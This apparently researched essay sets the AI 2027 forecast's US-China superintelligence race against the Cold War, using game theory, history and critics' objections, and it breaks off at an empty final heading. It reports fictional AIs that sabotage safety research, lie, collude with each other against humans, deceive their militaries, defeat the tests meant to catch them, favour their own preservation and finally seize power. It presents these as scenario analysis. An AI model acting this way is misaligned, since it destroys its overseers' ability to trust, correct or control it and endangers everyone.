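# The Cold War arms race as a model for the AI 2027 scenario

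## Arms races, the Cold War and how AI 2027 was written

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a forecast in story form about the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on 3 April 2025. In the story, the United States and China compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and fear of falling behind shapes nearly every decision the characters make. The rivalry is much like the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, a comparison Alexander has made himself. Judging how well it fits requires a little theory, some Cold War history and some knowledge of how the scenario was written.

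### The security dilemma

In an arms race, rivals build up a capability mainly because each fears the other's build-up. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safe make its rival feel less safe, so the rival responds in kind. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis traced the problem to anarchy, meaning that no authority above states makes and enforces rules between them. A state benefits from restraint if others show it too, but restraint can be ruinous if they do not, so even states that are content with the world as it is may end up arming against each other.

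According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later reassessment of Jervis's work, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether an observer can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. AI seems to worsen the dilemma on at least the second count. In AI 2027, the same training that makes a model good at programming also makes it good at hacking, so a foreign government watching that training cannot easily tell what it is for.

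A two-by-two game illustrates how an arms race can arise. Two states each choose whether to race or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, since both have spent heavily and neither has pulled ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival restrains itself and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both states race and each gets 1, although both would get 3 if they restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not resolve it, because a state that fully trusted its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

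An AI race adds a danger that this version leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) distinguishes the risk that a superintelligence escapes human control from the risks of losing the race or provoking a war, which are familiar from earlier arms races. Loss of control hurts the winner as much as the loser. Suppose that racing, by one state or both, carries a chance p of losing control of the AI, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, racing together is worth 1 − p, and mutual restraint is still worth 3. Once p exceeds 0.25, 4(1 − p) drops below 3 and restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. But racing remains the best reply to racing for any p below 1, because 1 − p is still more than the 0 a state gets by restraining alone.

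| A state's own choice | Rival restrains, no danger | Rival races, no danger | Rival restrains, p = 0.5 | Rival races, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

When p is 0.5, a state whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 3 from holding back too and 2 from racing, so it holds back. If the rival races, the state gets 0.5 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it races. The rival's project has already exposed everyone to the danger, so holding back would make the state no safer and would give up the chance of a draw.

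The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides restrain themselves and one in which both race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this structure a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In their example, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building looks less risky. If Washington became confident that the chance of China building one was below 10%, holding back would look less risky, even with no change in the technology.

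The two-by-two game also shows how much trust restraint requires. Let q be the probability that a state assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint then has an average payoff of 3q and racing has one of (1 − p)(1 + 3q), so restraint is better only if q exceeds (1 − p)/(3p). At p = 0.3, a state must be about 78% sure that its rival will hold back; at p = 0.5, one third is enough. Evidence of danger lowers the trust that each side needs, but it does not give either side more reason to trust the other. Two governments could study the same alarming test results, agree that p is 0.5, and race anyway because neither can see into the other's datacentres. Each also has to guess what the other believes about p, since a rival that puts the danger at 10% will race whatever anyone else does. Verification, the means by which each party to a treaty checks that the other is keeping it, is therefore important.

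The game is an illustration, not the model behind AI 2027, and its numbers are arbitrary. One is somewhat doubtful, because it scores being left behind at 0, the same as losing control of the AI. Real officials might think that way. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that leaders in an AI race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control. By contrast, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A leader who considered extinction far worse than defeat would prefer mutual restraint at a much lower p. But if a rival were already racing, that leader might race too, unless a second project added substantially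 to the danger.

### Four episodes from the Cold War

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American design on 29 August 1949. American analysts had thought 1953 was a more likely date. How much time the spying saved is still disputed, because Soviet engineers had to build the reactors and make the plutonium themselves. Someone who stole an AI model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained system, would have less left to do, because anyone with that file and the necessary chips can run the model.

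In the late 1950s American officials and politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. By late 1961 new intelligence, much of it from satellites, pointed to about four Soviet intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The American build-up went ahead anyway and eventually produced a force of a thousand Minuteman missiles. In the terms of the game, a government that wrongly puts q near zero will race, and its rival then faces a real race.

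By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither could gain by striking. This condition, known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), depended on missiles in hardened silos and on submarines that the enemy could not find. Defending cities could be dangerous under MAD, because a state with a working missile shield might believe that it could strike first and survive the reply. The ABM Treaty of 1972 therefore restricted both sides' anti-ballistic missile systems. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that deterrence must be deliberately maintained, even if it first arises as a by-product of stockpiling.

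Arms control agreements tended to cover only what each side could verify. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the on-site inspections needed to tell a bomb from an earthquake. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites, which worked because missile silos are large, fixed and easy to count from above. The two sides first opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors on a large scale under the INF Treaty of 1987, nearly four decades after the first Soviet bomb. That treaty abolished a whole class of missiles. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 added unarmed surveillance flights.

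### Race thinking before April 2025

Technology executives had been citing an AI race with China as an argument against regulation for some time before AI 2027. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that rules might slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster. A stronger argument holds that the first country with sufficiently powerful AI could dominate all the others, so America must get there first. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, says this argument became prominent in 2024. The two essays that did most to spread it were *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Ten years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for complete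 world domination.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which monitors the security implications of trade with China for Congress, made the argument part of its official advice. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. It recommended multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, which would give them top priority in defence procurement. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Mateusz notes that the journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence in it that Beijing was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage.

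Hendrycks and colleagues rejected the commission's plan in March 2025. They argued that a desert compound full of AI chips would be visible to satellites and open to attack, and that China would act before it succeeded. If the American project worked, they reasoned, China's survival would depend on American goodwill, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, China would suffer along with everyone else. China would therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, as would the United States if China were ahead.

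From this they derive mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such project. The threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs or chips, then to open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on datacentres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Moving a datacentre deep underground would be a poor defence, since construction could take three to five times as long and the site would remain exposed to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore present MAIM as already describing relations between the AI powers, and say governments should recognise and maintain it. Their plan for maintaining it also draws on the Cold War. Datacentres would be built far from cities, as missile silos were, and inspections in the spirit of Open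 Skies would help prevent attacks on datacentres that only run consumer chatbots.

In the two-by-two game, a believable threat of sabotage lowers the payoff of 4 that a lone racer can expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore does not count MAIM as a racing strategy, since mutual deterrence slows both sides down. Unlike MAD, which deters governments from using weapons they already have, MAIM must stop them from finishing something they are still building, and critics dispute whether threats can do that reliably.

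### Who wrote AI 2027, and how

Four people wrote the scenario's content, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast in which he anticipated sweeping controls on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite their text in a livelier style.

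Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then asked "what would happen next", wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then the slowdown ending, a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They recommend neither ending; their stated goal on the *AI 2027* website is predictive accuracy. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their median estimates were somewhat later, according to a note added to the website in November 2025.

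Up to the end of 2026, the forecast relies heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The group says it is much less confident about the period from 2027 onward, when AI speeds up AI research in the story. Most of the race's decisive moments fall in that period.

The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side. In one place, the AI Futures Project says "more than a dozen" exercises informed the scenario, and it says it has run over 30 in all. Each exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes taking part in one with about a dozen people around a conference table. The players included a US president, a White House chief of staff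 and one person representing the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the project ran the game in 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was bad for humanity, because the AI would put its own preservation first if forced to choose.

Each game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms any human programmer, China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy, and research on both sides is accelerating. The AI Futures Project starts there because it regards this as the last point in the story that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

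The exercises are useful evidence about what people do once a close race is under way, but much weaker evidence that one will start, because the rules set up a close race and a successful theft before anyone moves. The players the project mentions include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists, but no one from the Chinese government or Chinese industry. Beijing's moves in these games may therefore reflect American expectations more than what Beijing would do.

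In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a list of personal opinions, Alexander compares the AI race to the nuclear arms race just before one side wins. He imagines a Russia without nuclear weapons learning that America will have them next year. Russia can surrender or try something desperate to wreck the American programme. If America had the bomb and expected Russia to catch up, it would be tempted to strike while it could, and Alexander recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured doing so in 1947. If superintelligence confers the same kind of advantage, a Chinese government three months behind would have to consider drastic steps such as attacking American datacentres. Alexander thinks that, in the best case, this prospect leads both governments to make a deal, and he leaves readers to decide how likely that is.

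## How the US-China race unfolds and ends in the scenario

The American side of the race in *AI 2027* is at first a company, OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever American AI company is in front. In late 2025 OpenBrain decides to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research, in order to stay ahead of its American competitors and of DeepCent, its fictional Chinese counterpart. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 gives it a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. The model is worth stealing because anyone who copied it would get most of the same speed-up.

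### China merges its labs and steals Agent-2

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Although American export controls limit the chips China can buy, it has added the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips over the previous year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses this unit for all such totals. Chinese factories supplied a little over half of the 1.5 million, smugglers brought in 450,000, and legal imports made up the rest.

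The General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing to software, but hawks in the Party persuade him that China can no longer ignore the race. He orders the AI companies to share their findings, and over the next year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. Over 80% of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at Tianwan, the largest nuclear power plant in the world. Pooling chips is the obvious move for a country short of them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that a country's position in the race depends on how much compute it gives a single project, so the country that pools its chips better can catch up or even take the lead. The zone also protects the project from American hackers, which *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives as China's main reason for tightening security.

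Chinese intelligence has collected OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years. The model weights are harder to steal, and the agencies think they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security. Stealing Agent-1 now would multiply the pace of China's algorithmic progress by about 1.5, while waiting could get them a much better model or leave them unable to break in. They wait, and by January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

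In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government. Officials care most about its hacking ability. It is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can run at once. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain. The president's advisers from the technology industry reply that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. Before these take effect, China uses insider access to steal Agent-2's weights. An AI monitoring OpenBrain's network detects the theft, and the White House soon concludes that a foreign state is responsible.

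Dean reports that 21 of 27 people polled at a security workshop in November 2024 agreed that a state would probably steal a leading American model before 2030. The poll is small and isn't evidence for a theft in February 2027 in particular. To estimate the number of spies, he starts from the Manhattan Project, where he puts the rate at roughly 0.5% of the thousand most important employees. He estimates that the rate at OpenBrain peaks at 1% in 2026, or 20 of the 2,000 people with access to its main secrets. Detection is less certain than the theft. Ten people in a later poll gave the US government only a 47% chance of discovering such a theft within a month. If it had missed the theft in the scenario, it would have had no reason to retaliate.

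In the story, the US president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, but 40% of China's compute is now inside the zone, cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. Taiwan matters to both sides because its chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of America's AI chips.

Sabotage continues through 2027 without stopping either project. Dean estimates that American attacks reduce DeepCent's multiplier by 10% in August and 40% in December, while Chinese attacks never reduce OpenBrain's by more than 5%. He bases these figures mostly on judgement and partly on the poll of ten. If attackers had a larger advantage than he assumes, the race would look more like MAIM, with each side able to hold the other back.

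### Clearances, wiretaps and strike plans

After the theft, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. From May, the company's defence contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. The company can do without these people because AI now does most of the research, but some of them might have objected to what happens later.

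China does not steal the weights again. OpenBrain completes Agent-3 in March, only a month after the theft, and then closes many of the fast internet connections to its datacentres. Agent-3 is so large that a similar theft would now take more than three months, and American intelligence expects to detect any bigger operation in advance. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, so a model that took three months to steal would be of little use by then. This part of the plot depends on Agent-3's size, since a smaller model would be quicker to steal. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, because an employee can memorise them. One spy keeps passing them to Beijing until August, when the government wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and catches the spy.

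By then the mood among the few informed officials is "as grim as during the worst part of the Cold War". They ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in hacking could leave an opponent defenceless. The White House tightens chip controls and prepares to transfer other companies' datacentres to OpenBrain if the American lead is threatened. As a last resort, it asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. Diplomats outline an arms control treaty, but the administration would rather extend its lead.

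Beijing is considering equally drastic steps. The hawks want action against Taiwan, and even the doves propose another attempt to steal the model weights, perhaps by physically infiltrating a datacentre.

### The numbers in August 2027

China now has 10% of the world's compute, and American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. The United States leads China by seven to one, but OpenBrain leads DeepCent by only about two to one, because DeepCent uses nearly all of China's compute while OpenBrain's competitors own most of America's. If the US government pooled as much American compute as it could, OpenBrain's share would rise to 50% and its lead over DeepCent to five to one. China couldn't respond in the same way because it has already pooled its compute.

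OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. At a multiplier of 25, two calendar months produce 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, so a two-month lead amounts to about four years of such progress. That somewhat overstates the lead in August, because OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10 in June; averaging its June and August multipliers gives 35 months. Algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from compute, which is still growing at its usual rate.

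The table shows the effect of a one-month pause, measured in months of ordinary algorithmic progress, if the multipliers stay at 25 and 10.

| Who pauses for a month | OpenBrain's progress | DeepCent's progress | Change in the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 10 | +15 |
| Only the United States | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only China | 25 | 0 | +25 |

An American official who cares only about the lead will want to keep going whatever China does. That official will also prefer a race to a mutual pause, because the lead grows by 15 months for every month that both sides race. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. A mutual pause would benefit China by stopping the gap from growing, which is why the treaty offers come from Beijing and why they fail. Better verification would not be enough to change Washington's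 mind, because even a treaty that China kept perfectly would stop America's lead from growing. Washington would need another reason to stop, such as fear of its own AI or of a Chinese attack.

A pause by America alone looks like surrender, although America would not lose its lead immediately. With a constant multiplier of 10, DeepCent would need five months to make up 50 months of progress. But Dean has the multiplier rising to 200 in December, and if it grew by the same percentage each month until then, DeepCent would catch up in about two months. A safety investigation could easily take that long.

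### The committee vote

In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and raises the multiplier to 50. It is also misaligned: its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and, except on a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty. Agent-4 plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, but the evidence is circumstantial.

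The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and build a more transparent AI. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. The US government, worried about OpenBrain's power as well as its AI, sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

The committee hears that Agent-4 may be misaligned but that the evidence is inconclusive. It also hears that the whole project depends on Agent-4 and that DeepCent is two months behind. To slow down without losing its lead, America would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with missiles, or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

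### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. By November it has Agent-5, and DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary now wants a treaty, both because superintelligence could let America overthrow his government and because Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour talks. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them.

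In early 2028 the leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in the same position. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then warns the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons and preparing for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. American commanders put aside their reluctance to remove humans from military decisions, and both countries create special economic zones where AIs run new factories with few regulations. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The weapons under consideration include undersea drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once, threatening the retaliatory force that MAD depends on.

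In 2029 the two governments agree to end the build-up. At the AIs' suggestion, each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International inspectors monitor the replacement. But the real bargain is between the two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 serves them. It waits until it controls enough of the economy, then releases biological weapons in mid-2030 that kill almost everyone, and drones kill the survivors.

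### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts the Agent-4 copies off from their shared memory. It brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which must reason in English that humans can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without someone noticing. It is much weaker than Agent-4, with a multiplier of 20 compared with 70. DeepCent has caught up by December.

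The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to win back the lead. Five other American companies give up their most advanced AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, and their leaders join the combined project. China fears that it will never catch up and considers war unless it can get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an inspection agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Engineers on both sides have worked on ways to enforce a deal, but neither government fully trusts these methods or wants to be seen giving in, so the two sides reach no agreement.

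By January 2028 the enlarged safety team has produced Safer-2, which is aligned. China suspects that its own AI has the same problem as Agent-4 but cannot slow down without falling further behind. It therefore chooses a quick fix that seems convincing to everyone in the room but fails. Safer-3, the next American model, then gives the president three options: hold back and let China win, race hard, or make a deal. He chooses to race, and his strategy in the story is "We win, they lose". The slogan comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, but Ronald Reagan had described his policy towards the Soviet Union in almost the same words in 1977. Fixing alignment has made the White House more willing to race, because it has less to fear from its own AI.

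At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China shares the weights. China suspects a trick. It agrees to run American-designed tests in its own datacentres, but DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security there, and the tests find nothing wrong.

The following month DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. Under the deal, Safer-4, the American superintelligence, gets most of the resources in space for its side, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The two AIs again present the humans with a treaty and a jointly designed Consensus-1. Safer-4 tells the White House about the real deal, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the cover story. Each side gradually replaces its chips with ones that can run only AIs that obey the treaty. If a government broke the agreement when the work was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its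 own systems as well as everything its rival had. The governments therefore have to trust the AIs that designed the arrangement, but not each other.

Most people do well in this ending, but the Chinese leadership loses power around 2030, when its own AIs help protesters overthrow it in a bloodless coup. A world government forms, called the United Nations but controlled by the United States. The small Oversight Committee keeps control of the AIs, at least at first. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending, though it does favor voting to slow down. It also says in an appendix that the slowdown succeeds under optimistic technical assumptions.

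### What resembles the Cold War

In the scenario, spies steal America's most valuable secret, the US government responds by screening scientists for their politics, and China moves its researchers to a guarded site, much as both superpowers did with their bomb designers. AI 2027 calls China's lag in August 2027 an "AI gap", which recalls the supposed missile gap of the 1950s, but China's lag is real and growing. A closer parallel to that false alarm comes in 2028, when AIs with their own reasons for wanting an arms build-up tell each military what the other is planning. The treaty in the race ending comes with the phrase "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb that Reagan liked to quote in arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev.

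*AI 2027* draws on several histories, including the Cold War. It compares the conversion of factories to robot production with American industry in the Second World War. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander gives the example of Willow Run, a Ford plant that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. Officials in the story worry that an AI could escape and join a foreign enemy. There is a precedent in Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec capital with the help of its local rivals.

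### What does not

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, but a private company, OpenBrain, leads the race in the scenario. It sells products, lobbies the president and tells officials what they know about its models. Its leaders also persuade the president to reject China's best offer. In a later AI Futures Project variation, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain enters 2027 only a month ahead of two American rivals. A company with so small a lead could fall behind an American rival if it paused, even if China did nothing.

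China's theft of Agent-2 narrows the American lead but doesn't eliminate it. The theft helps China sooner than stolen bomb designs helped the Soviet Union, because Soviet engineers still had to make their own plutonium, whereas DeepCent has Agent-2 running efficiently within a month or so. But a bomb design stays useful for years, while Agent-2 is out of date almost as soon as China has it. DeepCent also has half of OpenBrain's compute, so it cannot use the model to improve its algorithms as quickly.

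The largest difference from the Cold War is that the AIs have goals of their own, which nuclear weapons did not. In both endings the AIs become a third party to the rivalry and reach an understanding with each other before the two governments do. Verification therefore has to cover the AIs' goals as well as the hardware. Cold War inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. The monitors in 2029 can confirm that every chip is running Consensus-1, but they have no reliable way to determine its goals.

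## Does the Cold War comparison fit? Critics and replies

Most critics of the Cold War comparison object not just to AI 2027 but to the whole idea of an AI race with China, which many US officials also accept. They question whether both countries want superintelligence, whether the two governments are the actors that matter, and whether getting ahead would gain either country anything.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

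Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the two countries have different goals. He says Washington is chasing AGI because it believes whoever gets it first will hold a lasting advantage, while Chinese companies are putting "good enough" AI into factories, hospitals and phones.

Official plans mostly fit that picture. The headline targets in the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A 2017 plan does aim to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but a country could achieve that without building superintelligence. Beijing has also required Chinese companies to seek approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington allowed the sales. A government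 that expected the next two years to settle the balance of power would probably not hold its own labs back.

The best evidence on the other side is military. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of a long American lead, describes Chinese strategists who hope AI will let their forces catch up with America's and then surpass them. The Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. This evidence shows that China's leaders want powerful AI, but not that they expect superintelligence or would reorganise the country to get it first.

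The disagreement is about China's intentions, which satellite photographs cannot show. If Washington is wrong about them, its mistake differs from the missile gap, which was an error about numbers. Estimates of China's present AI abilities are fairly close together. Graylin puts its best models two or three months behind America's, and Anthropic puts them at least several months behind.

AI 2027 answers part of this objection well. Its General Secretary also prefers manufacturing to software and commits to the race only in mid-2026, so Chinese plans from 2025 fit the scenario. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, imagines an even later start, with Xi Jinping declaring a national emergency only after America demonstrates a working AGI. So even if China isn't racing today, it may well start when it sees that America is about to win.

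But the reply makes the two-sided race depend on a single change of mind in Beijing, and the scenario's tabletop exercises are little help in judging how likely that is. It also makes the forecast depend partly on American behaviour, because an American sprint is one of the things most likely to make China join the race.

### Companies, open models and leaks

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line and that its secrets leak too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Companies also copy one another through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic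 has documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies ran through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If knowledge spreads like this, a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too.

Graylin adds that the Chinese side consists of many competing businesses. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract cloud customers, and users have downloaded them more than 700 million times. MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue abroad. Neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. A Soviet bomb-design bureau would probably not have finished a weapon without Stalin's knowledge or published the plans. Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, a power Beijing uses in AI 2027.

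The scenario allows for a good deal of leakage. A spy passes algorithmic secrets to Beijing for months, and DeepCent stays close behind OpenBrain through most of 2027. America stays ahead because of its compute, which nobody can copy. Arbel and Tokson's own exceptions weaken their argument. They accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades, because those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. Frontier AI depends on chips made with that process, so its hardware does not leak the way its algorithms may within months.

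The objection is largely right about AI up to now, but it is less reassuring than its supporters suggest, because additional contenders make restraint harder. In the two-by-two game, when the chance p of losing control was 0.5, a state needed to be only one-third sure that its rival would hold back. If it has four rivals that decide independently, and one racer is enough to break the agreement, it must be about 76% sure of each of them. When p is 0.3, the required confidence rises from 78% for a single rival to 94% for each of four.

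### What would the leader do next?

Gwern asks people who want to win the race what they would do afterwards. If America got AGI a year before China, it could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, bomb them, buy China off with a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects. Their success guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too, and they had no plan for dealing with this that anyone was willing to carry out.

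Graylin makes a related point with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In this comparison, the stag represents superintelligence, which America is pursuing by itself, and the hares represent the practical uses of AI, which China is collecting. But a player who hunts the stag alone always fails, whereas AI 2027 assumes that one project can build superintelligence without help and gain enormously from it. The comparison therefore assumes that a lone project will fail, which is the point in dispute.

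AI 2027 argues that a small lead matters because AI will do the research. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained the mathematics in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The ratio between leader and follower stays the same if every AI improves exponentially, but it grows if improvement is faster than exponential.

A leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a project's capability is 1/m, where m is the number of months until that capability would, in theory, become infinite. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. A follower three months behind has capability 1/(m + 3), so the leader is ahead by a factor of (m + 3)/m. That factor is 1.25 when the leader has a year to go, 2 at three months and 4 at one month.

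No technology grows without limit. When the leader runs short of chips, electricity or good ideas, the follower starts to catch up, and Arbel and Tokson expect that to happen early because diminishing returns are normal. Recent evidence does support the first half of the argument in *AI 2027*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

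It is less clear how far this will go. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a major result, but on a task whose answer can be checked.

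Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and military procurement partly supports this. Graylin says the US military can take over 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work, several times as long as Graylin's estimate of America's lead over China. Anthropic's paper, by contrast, assumes that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. In AI 2027, slow adoption hardly matters at first because the speed-up takes place inside OpenBrain. Later, the scenario relies on special economic zones with few regulations to get round it.

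Automated research could plausibly make a lead grow, but that doesn't answer Gwern's objection. In the slowdown ending, the American president asks Safer-3 what to do and chooses from a list of three options. Gwern had already dismissed asking the AGIs for ideas as "an unserious response", on the grounds that they can only suggest the same unpleasant choices. Even then, America's AI has to bargain with DeepCent-2 rather than win outright.

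### Does nuclear deterrence carry over?

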